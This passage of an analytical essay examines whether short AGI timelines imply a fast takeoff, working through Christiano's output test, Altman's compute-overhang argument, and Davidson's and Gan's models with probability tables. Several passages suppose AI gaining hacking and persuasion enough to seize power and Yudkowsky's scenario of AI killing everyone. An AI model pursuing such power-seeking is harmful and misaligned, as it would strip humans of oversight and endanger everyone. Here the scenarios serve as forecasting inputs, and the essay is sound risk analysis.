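He also raised his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, from 25% to 50%, based on the same evidence of what large models could do and how quickly revenue and investment were rising. Strong revenue growth can therefore make both a slow takeoff and an early one look more likely, even though the two are hard to reconcile. Someone who gives 76% to a slow takeoff and 50% to transformation "soon" has to give at least 26% to both happening. They can do this if "soon" means within fifteen years, but they have to lower one of the numbers if it means within three.

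### The case against watching output

All of this assumes that economic output, or revenue as an early sign of it, is the right thing to watch. Christiano chose output as "a good barometer for other transformative effects", including large military advantages, in a passage quoted in *heretical thoughts on ai*, a forum discussion of an essay by the economist Eli Dourado. He expected very powerful AI to raise growth to something like 50% a year, and incredibly powerful AI to raise it to 100% some years later. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both think output could look normal until it is too late.

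Kokotajlo cares more about the point of no return than about economic growth, and he doubts that growth will speed up at about the same time as that point is reached. Each event will follow, after some delay, from a different set of AI capabilities. They would coincide only if the two sets were closely related and the delays were similar, and he thinks anyone who expects this has to argue for it.

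He lists ways the point of no return could come before the economic growth. Developers might not yet have invented the capabilities that make the economy grow, or companies might not have used them widely enough, or for long enough, to affect output. For example, AI might become good enough to run factories in 2029, and good enough at hacking and persuasion to seize power in 2030. If seizing power takes one year and rebuilding the world's factories takes six, the point of no return comes in 2031 and the growth in 2035.

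The argument about delays doesn't establish the order by itself, because growth could just as easily come first if the two events depend on different capabilities. The reason to favour Kokotajlo's order is that raising world output requires millions of organisations to change how they work, while a disaster might require only a few systems in a few places. If he is right, the useful early signs are different. He wanted the debate to focus on whether there will be smaller disasters that serve as warnings, and whether AI tools will be powerful enough, early enough, to help researchers make more advanced AI safe.

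Yudkowsky's position is more extreme than the fast takeoff Christiano described, in which annual growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't his view. He mostly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, with no measurable period of 3,000% growth.

If he is right, growth would look ordinary both twenty years before the end and one year before it. The IMF's 3.1% is therefore compatible with his view, but it doesn't favour that view over a slow takeoff in the 2040s, since growth in 2026 would be ordinary in that case too. The present figures are substantial evidence only against the view that a slow takeoff is nearly over. People who think growth is the wrong measure can't also treat ordinary growth as much evidence for their view.

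### Capability and its spread

Dourado's essay argued for expecting slow economic effects from AI, because regulation and other obstacles hold back many of the largest industries, so even very capable AI might not raise output much. If AI has little effect on the economy until late, whether its takeoff is sudden depends on what "takeoff" means. Participants in the discussion had to sort out whether it meant the growth of output, as in the passage from Christiano, or the growth of AI's capabilities.

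Slow economic effects make Christiano's test harder to pass, but they don't show that capabilities will jump. If hospitals take ten years to approve an AI doctor, the delay comes from how hospitals work, so we can't use it to predict whether next year's model will be slightly or vastly better than this year's.

Steady progress can look sudden from outside. Suppose the best AI systems become twice as capable every year, but firms use systems that are three years old because reorganising work around them takes that long. After six years, the best systems are 64 times as capable as at the start, while the ones in use are only eight times as capable. In the seventh year, the best systems become able to install themselves and do the work without any reorganisation, so firms switch to them at once. The capability in use rises sixteenfold in one year, from 8 to 128, although the best systems have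 only doubled in capability.

Conversely, a laboratory might make the same sixteenfold leap overnight. If firms then took eight years to adopt it at a steady rate, the capability in use would grow by 41% a year. An economist looking only at output would see a gradual takeoff even though the leap in the laboratory was sudden.

Neither growth nor revenue can settle whether AI capabilities are partway through a long rise, because both also depend on adoption. Revenue is the closer measure, since it rises as soon as someone pays for AI, even if the rest of the economy hasn't changed. But it still depends on how many customers want the product and how quickly they adopt it. Davidson's measure avoids most of this delay because it tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform. Someone who thinks AI passed 20% of those tasks a year ago should conclude that takeoff has begun on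 his measure, even if economic growth looks normal. The whole takeoff can then last longer than the time left until AGI, because part of it has already happened.

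## Whether an early arrival date changes the speed

The earlier inferences treat the date of AGI as evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Some people make a different claim, that reaching AGI early would itself make takeoff slower, or faster. If they are right, anyone who can speed up or delay AI also has some control over takeoff speed.

An early arrival date affects takeoff speed only through what has or hasn't built up by then, such as chips, money, better algorithms and rival laboratories. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant imagined everyone on Earth hibernating for twenty years and then resuming where they left off. AGI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast. If a century of technical progress happened overnight instead, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day.

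### Altman's case for arriving early

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that short timelines and a slow takeoff were probably the safest combination. He also thought short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang". An overhang is unused computing power or money that would let developers scale AI up abruptly. If the first AGI arrives while chips are scarce, its developers can't run millions of copies or train a much larger successor until more chips are made.

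Altman measures takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors, roughly as Bostrom does, so his claim doesn't have the calendar problem that short timelines create under Christiano's test.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Altman and reconstructs the reasoning behind his claim. The paper accepts that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, because people would have the same amount of time during takeoff and more time before it. It argues only that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon. Later on, a new computing technology or a large influx of capital might suddenly increase the supply of chips. A moratorium on large training runs would also let unused computing power accumulate.

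Their other reason is coordination. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and most openly took the risks of AI seriously. Training a leading model also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Over time, more laboratories may catch up or split off from existing ones, and the newcomers may be less cautious. If the leaders can agree to slow down, takeoff will last longer than the hardware alone would require.

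One commenter replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can build AGI sooner and still get a fast takeoff.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause agreement between two countries, gives some support to the argument from coordination. In its main example, the lagging country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, which leaves the leader much less time to detect cheating and respond. So if rivals become more equal over time, waiting makes an agreement harder to keep. But these figures depend on assumed inputs, and governments that wait may see clearer evidence of danger, which would give them more reason to agree.

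### How much extra computing power matters

The same model can give a rough idea of how strong Altman's effect might be. In it,

rate of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research)

Takeoff starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research productivity rises tenfold in between. Computing power doubles every six months, which by itself doubles the rate of progress every year. At full speed this takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads.

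The next table changes only the computing power that developers have when takeoff starts. The 18-month duration is Gan's, and the others follow from the equation.

| Computing power at the start | How this could happen | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | A better algorithm brings the Automated Coder forward by a year | 27 months |
| Baseline | | 18 months |
| 4 times the baseline | The Automated Coder comes a year later while chips keep accumulating, or on the same date after a fourfold rise in investment | 11 months |
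| 16 times the baseline | The Automated Coder comes two years later while chips keep accumulating | 6.5 months |

If takeoff starts a year earlier, it ends only three or four months earlier, because it also takes longer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends this trade. It argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can test safety methods on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate things that already exist.

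Delaying takeoff by a year gives people 12 more months beforehand but about seven fewer during takeoff. A commenter on the post guessed at a similar tradeoff for a pause. If algorithms and hardware contribute equally to progress, and only work on algorithms stops, then gaining six months now would mean losing about three later.

These durations depend on computing power quadrupling every year, and with slower growth the date would matter less. A year's wait and a fourfold rise in investment produce the same 11-month takeoff because the equation contains computing power but not the date. Altman's argument therefore works if AGI comes early because someone found a better algorithm, but not if it comes early because firms bought more chips, since those chips will still be there when it arrives.

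### Spare money and spare chips

Kokotajlo's point that a young industry can still increase its spending by several orders of magnitude is, by contrast, a reason to expect a faster takeoff if AGI arrives early. If AGI arrives later, developers will have already made most of that increase, and progress will depend on slower improvements in hardware and algorithms.

Kokotajlo and Altman both worry about an overhang of unused resources. Kokotajlo means mostly money that nobody has spent on AI yet, which shrinks as the industry matures, while Altman means existing computing power, which grows. The investment boom of 2025 and 2026 turns that unspent money into computing power.

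The capital spending that forecasters expected from the five largest US technology firms in 2026 is roughly 0.8% of world output. The industry as a whole can still multiply its spending by about ten, since 8% of world output is conceivable in an emergency, but not by a hundred, which would take about 76%.

A single training run has more room to grow, because it uses only a small share of the world's chips. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that the share used by the largest run could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. Around the start of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. But if the world's supply of AI computing power also quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, the largest run's share hardly changes, and the room for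 growth shrinks much more slowly than Davidson expected.

The boom therefore weakens Kokotajlo's argument but does not refute it. A developer with AGI in 2028 could still scale up abruptly, mainly by taking chips from other uses. Altman's comparison also still holds, since there should be fewer chips in 2028 than in 2035, but it is less reassuring. Planned capital spending for 2026 is around five times what large technology firms spent in 2022, so even an early AGI would now arrive when there are a great many chips.

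These chips are arguably not unused, because they are serving customers. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Moving all of the customers' share into capability research would speed up progress by only about 38%, because of the square root in the equation. By that measure, a laboratory could gain more by buying or seizing other people's chips than by redirecting its own.

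### Building more chips

In early 2024, Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories. The obvious objection was that he shouldn't be trying to increase the supply of chips if the danger is that AGI will arrive when they are plentiful. The participant who proposed the hibernation example argued that people who want a slow takeoff should speed up everything except the main bottleneck, and that most people with Altman's views think this bottleneck is chips.

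Another participant, who worked on AI chips, thought it mattered whether the chips were in use. He imagined that investors ignored AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. Computing power that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and whoever tried to build AI could scale it up enormously at once. If laboratories instead use every new chip as soon as it is made, they learn what each increase in scale does before the next one. He also thought that chips specialised for today's models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI.

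The critic answered that factories can switch to making other chips, and that extra supply makes all chips cheaper.

Using chips as they are made probably makes progress smoother before AGI. But developers could still switch those chips to running AGI on the day it appears, and having more chips would let them run more copies. Altman defines takeoff as starting at AGI, so the objection to his chip plans seems right, unless AGI needs hardware that the new factories can't supply.

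### Arriving early by spending more

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* addresses the difference between having a short timeline and making it shorter. In the model, the capability of AI is a sum of three terms:

log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

An explosive takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed threshold, roughly when AI can automate more than 90% of cognitive work. Each of the three inputs has a limit to how far it can improve, and its overhang is the improvement still left when the takeoff begins.

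Because the threshold is fixed, using up one overhang sooner leaves more of another. If investment supplies an extra factor of ten, hardware and software together need to supply ten times less. Developers then reach the threshold with worse algorithms, and the AI has more easy improvements left to find. The author thinks software is the largest of the three overhangs and the quickest to use up, since improving it doesn't require building factories first.

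A developer that does a bigger training run also has more computers to run the finished model on. The author estimates that a hundredfold rise in investment allows the developer to run ten times as many copies, which together do about three times as much research.

In the baseline run, AI improves at a maximum rate of 24 orders of magnitude a year. If developers use up the investment overhang three times as quickly before takeoff, the maximum rises to 52. Without the extra copies of AI researchers, the same change raises it only from 25.5 to 28, so those copies account for nearly all of the effect. The author chose several of the model's numbers arbitrarily and warns that these rates are much more illustrative than predictive, so the model is at most evidence about the direction of the effect.

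An early arrival date can go with a slower or a faster takeoff, depending on why AGI arrives early. If AGI needs only a small training run, it will arrive early and takeoff will be slower, because its developers can run fewer copies. But if developers bring AGI forward by investing more, takeoff will probably be faster. Pausing work on algorithms while hardware improves would probably also make takeoff faster, because developers would reach the threshold with more computing power and more software improvements still to make. When timelines are long, extra investment today doesn't change the speed, because spending would have reached its limit before takeoff anyway.

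The author therefore suggests working on software, even though this also brings AGI closer. For example, it might be safer to get ten AI researchers in 2029 by running existing models at a thousand times the normal cost than to wait until 2030 and suddenly be able to run 10,000 AI researchers cheaply.

A commenter objected that the model treats the investment overhang as constant, when it doubles every couple of years as the world produces more AI chips. Over ten years, it grows by a factor of about 30. Spending quickly now gives the overhang less time to grow, which is also Altman's argument. The author found the point interesting and hoped to correct the model. Until someone does, it is hard to know whether the greater room for software improvement would matter more than the smaller supply of chips if AI arrives early.

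The author also raised the growth of spending in Davidson's model, and the maximum takeoff speed rose there too. That is mildly reassuring, though the author didn't think it was enough to show the simpler model was right.

### How Davidson's model connects date and duration

Davidson's model produces a date for AGI and a length for takeoff from the same inputs. It starts from "effective compute", which is the computing power in the largest training run adjusted for better algorithms:

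effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

The two quantities that matter most are the effective compute that AGI requires and how much more that is than the compute required for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AGI requires 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that this is 10,000 times as much as the 20% level requires, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

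He admits that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a factor of only about 100. But AI may be far better at some tasks than others, so it could automate the first 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest.

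To convert the gap into a duration, he first assumes that AI doesn't help with its own development. Developers quickly gain one factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips. Effective compute then grows by about 0.4 factors of ten a year, so the remaining three take between seven and eight years. A more careful treatment of bottlenecks raises the total to about 12 years.

Letting AI do part of the research brings it down to about five. If AI automates a fraction *x* of research tasks, the model multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the rest. With enough copies of the AI, the multiple can rise to 1/(1 − *x*)^3 on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. Automating half of the tasks therefore makes research two to eight times as productive.

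He then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff was shorter than five years, partly because a very large gap is impossible when AGI needs little computing power, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Davidson also reran the model with a much lower requirement for AGI. The last three rows of the table give his own probabilities, which adjust for what the model leaves out. They come from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report.

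| | AGI needs about 10^36 operations | AGI needs about 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |
| Median length of takeoff in the model | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Middle 80% of takeoff lengths in the model | 0.8–12.5 years | 0.5–6.1 years |
| Davidson's probability of a takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Davidson's probability of a takeoff under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
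| Davidson's probability of a takeoff under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

When AGI is easier to build, it comes sooner and takeoff is shorter. One reason is that if AGI needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap can't be larger than 1,000. The other reason, from Kokotajlo, is that when AGI comes early, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using more of them. In the model, that share triples every year until it reaches a limit.

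The effect on takeoff length is fairly small, though. If AGI requires 100,000 times fewer operations, it arrives almost ten years earlier, but the median takeoff is only 14 months shorter. Very long takeoffs depend much more on how difficult AGI is. Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 operations.

Changing the gap instead reverses the relationship, as expected from the fixed-difficulty argument. Davidson found that, with the requirement for AGI held constant, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays AGI by three. In this model, takeoff can therefore be fast if AGI comes early because it is easy to build, or slow if it comes early because early systems help a lot.

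Some of his scenarios show both effects. When he raises the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39, he also widens the gap from 10,000 to a million. AGI then comes only six years later, in 2050 instead of 2044. In Cotra's biological anchors model, where AI doesn't speed up research before AGI, the same increase in difficulty delays AGI by 12 years.

### Before AGI and after it

Davidson's results seem to favour Kokotajlo over Altman, but they mostly concern the period before AGI, while Altman was talking about the period after it. An early AGI could shorten the first period and lengthen the second.

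Davidson expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because the computers that trained AGI could run about ten trillion copies of it to do research, by his best guesses. He makes an exception if AGI takes less than 10^28 operations to train, because there might then be too few copies to speed up research much. This is a more precise version of Altman's argument.

Suppose training takes about four months and each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, as Davidson assumes. If training AGI requires 10^28 operations, the hardware used for training can then run about 100,000 copies, which isn't an overwhelming number compared with the tens of thousands of people who work on leading AI systems. If it requires 10^31, the hardware can run about 100 million. An AGI that takes little compute to train may also take little to run, which would raise both numbers. So Altman's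 effect can matter a lot if AGI is very easy to build, but it has mostly disappeared even in the version of Davidson's model where AGI arrives in 2034.

The exception may no longer apply. One estimate from early 2025 put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 operations of effective compute, growing about twelvefold a year. If that pace continued, developers passed 10^28 around the end of 2025. Unless those systems were already AGI, AGI needs more than 10^28 operations, and there will be plenty of copies when it arrives.

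The same estimates change the rest of Davidson's forecast. His original model had effective compute growing only about 2.5-fold a year. With the faster growth and a lower requirement of about 2 × 10^32 operations, the model's date for full automation moves from around 2040 to around 2030, and the period between society waking up to AI and full automation shrinks from four years to two or three. The faster growth and the lower requirement both contribute to these changes, so we can't attribute the shorter takeoff to the early date.

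### The AI Futures scenario and GATE

The AI Futures Project's 18-month example covers only one takeoff, so we can't use it to compare different arrival dates. Gan's equation reproduces the example without copying the group's forecasting model, and we can use it to see which assumptions affect both the arrival date and the speed.

If computing power stopped growing when the Automated Coder arrived, takeoff would last 32 months instead of 18. Growth in computing power also helps developers reach the Automated Coder, so faster growth brings its arrival forward and shortens takeoff. Anything that makes research more productive at every level of capability does the same.

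How much AI helps with research after the Automated Coder affects how long takeoff lasts, but not when the Automated Coder arrives. In the example, AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of takeoff. If it made no difference, takeoff would last 30 months, but the Automated Coder would arrive on the same date. Two forecasters who agree about when AI will automate coding can therefore expect takeoffs that differ by a year if they disagree about how much better AI will get at research afterwards. This assumption also changes the date when takeoff ends, so a later end date will go with a longer takeoff even when the start date is unrelated to the duration.

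GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, shares the central assumption of Davidson's model that AI can do more tasks as effective compute grows. Lowering the effective compute needed for full automation should therefore bring the date forward, and should also shorten takeoff if the gap between the compute needed for the first tasks and the last shrinks too. The main difference is that GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, given what AI will later be able to do. If investors foresee that AGI will be cheap to build, they spend heavily before it arrives, so fewer of the tenfold increases Kokotajlo describes are left for takeoff. That should weaken the connection between an early date and a fast takeoff, but only to the extent that real investors foresee AGI.

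## How far the inference goes when timelines are uncertain

The argument from short timelines assumes that AGI is near, but few forecasters are sure of that. In December 2025, even Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI that could do all of a laboratory's coding was 2030, gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. A forecaster with this kind of uncertainty can't simply rule out a slow takeoff, and has to ask how much a partial belief in early AGI should lower the probability of a slow takeoff.

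### A ceiling on early dates

If a slow takeoff can't happen when AGI arrives within ten years, then every future with AGI that soon has a fast takeoff. It follows that

P(AGI within ten years) ≤ P(fast takeoff)

"Fast" here covers every way of failing Christiano's test, including a world where AGI arrives and output never doubles within a year. Someone who gives a 40% chance to AGI within ten years but only 30% to a fast takeoff is being inconsistent, and must lower the first number or raise the second. A 20% chance of AGI within ten years would be consistent with a 30% chance of a fast takeoff.

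When Kokotajlo pointed out the tension in 2021, he guessed that Christiano had resolved it by doubting short timelines. Christiano replied that he already gave about 30% to a fast takeoff, and that nobody should give it a very low probability. He also doubted that the arguments about timelines were solid enough to support 20% or more for the next ten years. His 30% for a fast takeoff allowed up to 30% for short timelines, so a figure below 20% was consistent with it. Kokotajlo admitted that he had missed or forgotten the 30% figure, and said they disagreed much less than he had thought.

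Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 70% on what he called the intuitive definition. He put it at about 85% on the output test because Bensinger's list of conditions had impressed him. These figures set a high upper limit on the probability of very short timelines.

The condition also limits what each man could believe about later dates. Suppose Christiano gave 15% to AGI within ten years, and all of that went with a fast takeoff. Only 15 points of his 30% for fast takeoff would be left for the other 85% of futures, so he would have to give slow takeoff a probability of about 82% if AGI came later. If he gave 20% to early AGI, that probability would rise to about 88%. So as his timelines shorten, he can keep his 30% only by becoming more confident that late takeoffs are slow.

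Suppose Kokotajlo, who gives 85% to a fast takeoff, gave 60% to AGI within ten years (an invented figure). Even if takeoff were fast in all of those futures, they would account for only 60 of his 85 points, and the other 25 would have to come from the remaining 40% of futures. He would therefore expect a fast takeoff even if AGI came late, so short timelines couldn't be his only reason for expecting one.

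In 2022, Christiano guessed there was a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By a singularity he meant something like world output doubling every year or two. A commenter told him that if he gave 50% to 2030 instead, he should expect a faster takeoff. This is right if a slow takeoff can't finish by 2030, because he would then have to give a fast takeoff at least a 50% chance. His 40% for 2040 doesn't set a similar minimum, because 18 years is long enough for a slow takeoff.

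The premise that a slow takeoff rules out AGI within ten years is too strong, though, since the calendar alone rules out only the next three or four. If slow takeoff has some probability *s* even when AGI arrives within ten years, the ceiling rises:

P(AGI within ten years) ≤ P(fast takeoff) / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 10%, someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance can give early AGI at most a 33% chance. If *s* is 50%, the limit rises to 60%, and the condition hardly constrains anyone.

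### How fast the early takeoff would be

Even if AGI came within ten years, Christiano expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky did. His median estimate for the length of takeoff in that case was about a year, and he thought it very likely to last more than two months.

Short timelines therefore moved Christiano across the line between slow and fast takeoff but left him far from Yudkowsky's position. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thought takeoff could last from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. In another discussion, Christiano gave a 10–20% probability to the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined. If that was part of his 30% for fast takeoff, between a third and two-thirds of that 30% was for milder takeoffs.

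A takeoff lasting a year would give researchers some chance to test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and learn from how they behave. In a takeoff of a few hours, they would have to rely on whatever safety methods they had already worked out. Someone convinced that AGI is near still needs a separate argument to conclude that takeoff will take hours.

### How much a shift in timelines matters

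The next table divides the possible dates into three ranges and gives a probability of slow takeoff for each. The numbers are invented, though the totals are close to Christiano's.

| AGI arrives in | Probability of this date range | Probability of slow takeoff if so | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 10 to 20 years | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Over 20 years | 60% | 85% | 51% |
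| Total | 100% | | 67.5% |

Suppose new evidence raises the probability of AGI within ten years from 15% to 25%, and the probabilities of the other two ranges fall in proportion, to about 22% and 53%. This is a large change in timelines, but the probability of a slow takeoff falls only from 67.5% to about 61%. Certainty that AGI is less than ten years away would lower it to 10%.

| Probability of AGI within ten years | Resulting probability of slow takeoff |
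|---|---|
| 15% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% |

A fast takeoff becomes more likely than a slow one only when the probability of AGI within ten years passes about 41%. As that probability rises, the chance of a slow takeoff depends little on which later dates become less likely. If it rises by ten percentage points, the chance of a slow takeoff is 62.5% when all ten points come from the 10-to-20-year range and 60% when they all come from the range beyond 20 years.

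With proportional scaling, the size of the change depends on one difference:

change in P(slow) = change in P(near) × [P(slow | near) − P(slow | later)]

In this example, the probability of slow takeoff is 10% if AGI is near and about 78% if it comes later. The difference is 68 points, so each ten-point rise in the probability of near AGI lowers the probability of slow takeoff by about seven points. The drop can't exceed ten points with any choice of numbers.

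The reverse inference, from takeoff speed to timelines, works the same way. In the first table, AGI within ten years has a 42% chance if takeoff is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. If someone's probability of a slow takeoff rises from 67.5% to 80% because of evidence unrelated to dates, their probability of AGI within ten years should fall from 15% to 10%, which is a drop of a third but only five percentage points.

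### The rule and its assumption

These calculations use a rule called Jeffrey conditioning, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning applies when someone learns for certain that a statement is true. Forecasters rarely learn anything so definite about AGI. A new AI model might persuade them to move some probability from later dates to earlier ones, and Jeffrey's rule carries that shift over to their other beliefs:

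P_new(slow) = Σ P_old(slow | date range) × P_new(date range)

The sum runs over all the date ranges, using the new probability of each range and the old probability of a slow takeoff within it. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022), a philosophy paper about Jeffrey's work, calls the requirement that these conditional probabilities stay the same "rigidity". It argues that rigidity can fail, because a change in one belief can be a reason to change the conditional probabilities as well. The paper therefore treats conditioning as a tool that requires judgment, not as a valid rule of inference.

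The ceiling on early dates doesn't depend on rigidity, because it applies to beliefs held at a single moment. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms of probability connect these beliefs but don't determine how to change them in light of new evidence. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every number in the table, read the same news, and end up with different probabilities of a slow takeoff without either being incoherent.

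People can also change their minds about the conditional probabilities without learning anything new about dates. Someone partly convinced by the case for arriving early in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* might raise their probability of slow takeoff given near AGI from 10% to 30%. A ten-point rise in the probability of near AGI would then lower the probability of slow takeoff by about five points instead of seven. If they raised that conditional probability above the other two, shorter timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely. That is hard to defend on Christiano's test, because near AGI leaves little time to meet it, but the date matters less on Altman's definition, which measures takeoff from AGI onward.

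In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that the AI Futures Project's model links shorter timelines to faster takeoffs, but that he wasn't sure this was correct. Part of him shared Altman's worry about a compute overhang and thought that takeoff should be extremely fast if AGI comes late. In the example, if the probability of a slow takeoff given AGI in more than 20 years falls from 85% to 60%, the overall probability of a slow takeoff falls from 67.5% to 52.5%, without any change in timelines. That is about twice the effect of raising the chance of AGI within ten years from 15% to 25%.

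### Evidence that bears on both

Rigidity is most likely to fail when the evidence that shortened someone's timelines is also evidence about takeoff. Suppose AI keeps improving steadily as developers add computing power, and a forecaster responds by raising the chance of AGI within ten years to 25%. Gradualists predicted this steady improvement, so the forecaster might also raise the probability of a slow takeoff in the three date ranges from 10%, 60% and 85% to 20%, 70% and 90%. The total comes to 68%, almost exactly where it started, because these modest changes to the conditionals offset the effect of the shorter timelines.

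People use the same observations to estimate both AI timelines and takeoff speed. In one forum exchange, a participant expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. The participant based this partly on how language models have developed, because something close to them could plausibly become AGI. Even if AGI came from a different approach, the participant thought, the progress of language models would be a guide to how quickly that approach would improve. Many people cite the same progress as their main reason for expecting AGI soon. The fast-growing revenue in Christiano's test also affects both estimates.

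But steady improvement is stronger evidence for a gradual takeoff than for a slow one. Davidson gives about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year even if progress has no jumps. Sarma and colleagues note that even aggressive forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. If AGI arrives within three or four years, the probability of passing Christiano's test should therefore stay close to zero however smooth progress has been. Most of the adjustment for smooth progress belongs in the later date ranges.

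Some evidence points towards both short timelines and a fast takeoff. If AI turns out to be very good at speeding up AI research, AGI will probably come sooner, and progress will probably be faster once AI does all of the research. The AI Futures Project ran its model many times with different inputs. In 17% of the runs, improvements in AI's research judgment alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs in which AI surpassed human coders in 2027, the figure was 35%.

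This roughly doubles the chance of a very sharp acceleration, but about two-thirds of the early runs still lack one. The group also built part of the link into the runs by assuming that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research judgment too. That seems a reasonable guess, but the runs can't count as independent evidence for it.

### Timelines that already contain a takeoff

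Kokotajlo asked in 2021 whether Cotra's low probability of AGI within ten years came partly from expecting a slow takeoff. He knew about her adjustment for what investors would have noticed, and wondered whether she had also given less weight to some of the low-end biological comparisons because they seemed inconsistent with a slow takeoff.

If she had, there would have been nothing wrong with her forecast, because beliefs about takeoff are a legitimate reason to change a timeline. But it would be a mistake to cite the resulting timeline as a further reason to expect a slow takeoff, because she would be using the belief to support itself.

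The earlier numbers can be used to illustrate how this inflates confidence. A forecaster finds a good argument for slow takeoff and raises their probability of slow takeoff from 67.5% to 80%, which lowers their probability of AGI within ten years from 15% to 10%. They then treat their longer timelines as new evidence and add about three more percentage points to slow takeoff, which lengthens their timelines again. Each round adds less than the one before, but only the first increase, to 80%, is based on evidence. A believer in fast takeoff can make the same mistake in the other direction.

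A takeoff assumption is harder to spot when it is inside a model. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model whose central forecast for superhuman coding was up to five years later than its predecessor's. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it surpasses human coders. On Christiano's account, takeoff is slow in large part because early AI systems gradually speed up research. Anyone who infers takeoff speed from the model's date is therefore partly recovering what the modellers had already assumed.

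A forecaster can check whether their timeline already depends on their view of takeoff speed by asking how it would change if they became certain that takeoff would be fast. If the date wouldn't move, they can use it as evidence about takeoff. If it would move ten years earlier, they should first work out what their timeline would be without any view on takeoff speed.

### When the same people hold both beliefs

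If forecasters who expect AGI soon also tend to expect a fast takeoff, the pattern could come from their general outlook rather than a real connection between timelines and takeoff speed. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, started from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering than their more optimistic colleagues. Heninger had expected the reverse, because people who think current efforts are failing have more reason to look for alternatives.

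He guessed that the experts first decided how bad the whole situation was and then answered each question to match. People who think about AI might do the same. Someone generally gloomy about AI could give the gloomy answer on timelines, takeoff speed, the difficulty of making AI safe, and the competence of governments, even where these questions are mostly unrelated.

Kokotajlo replied that timelines and takeoff speed, at least, should be strongly correlated, and that he was surprised people's views on them weren't more correlated. He said the main common cause was the difficulty of building AGI. Richard Korzekwa suggested that several pessimistic views might come from a single belief, that ordinary AI research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning. He didn't see why that belief should also make people confident that, for example, narrower AI systems hardly matter. Kokotajlo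 largely agreed, and thought someone should test how strongly people's views on such questions correlate.

Heninger made a rough check using AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared three pairs of answers, two of which concerned timelines and takeoff. One pair compared the date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance with their probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after human-level AI arrived. The other compared their probability of human-level AI within 20 years with their probability that vastly smarter AI would follow within two years. Neither pair looked correlated.

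This is weak evidence against a shared outlook, because Heninger suspected AI safety researchers of having one, and few of the respondents would have been AI safety researchers. He was also unsure how to interpret the result, since the respondents might have had detailed models of the future or no model at all.

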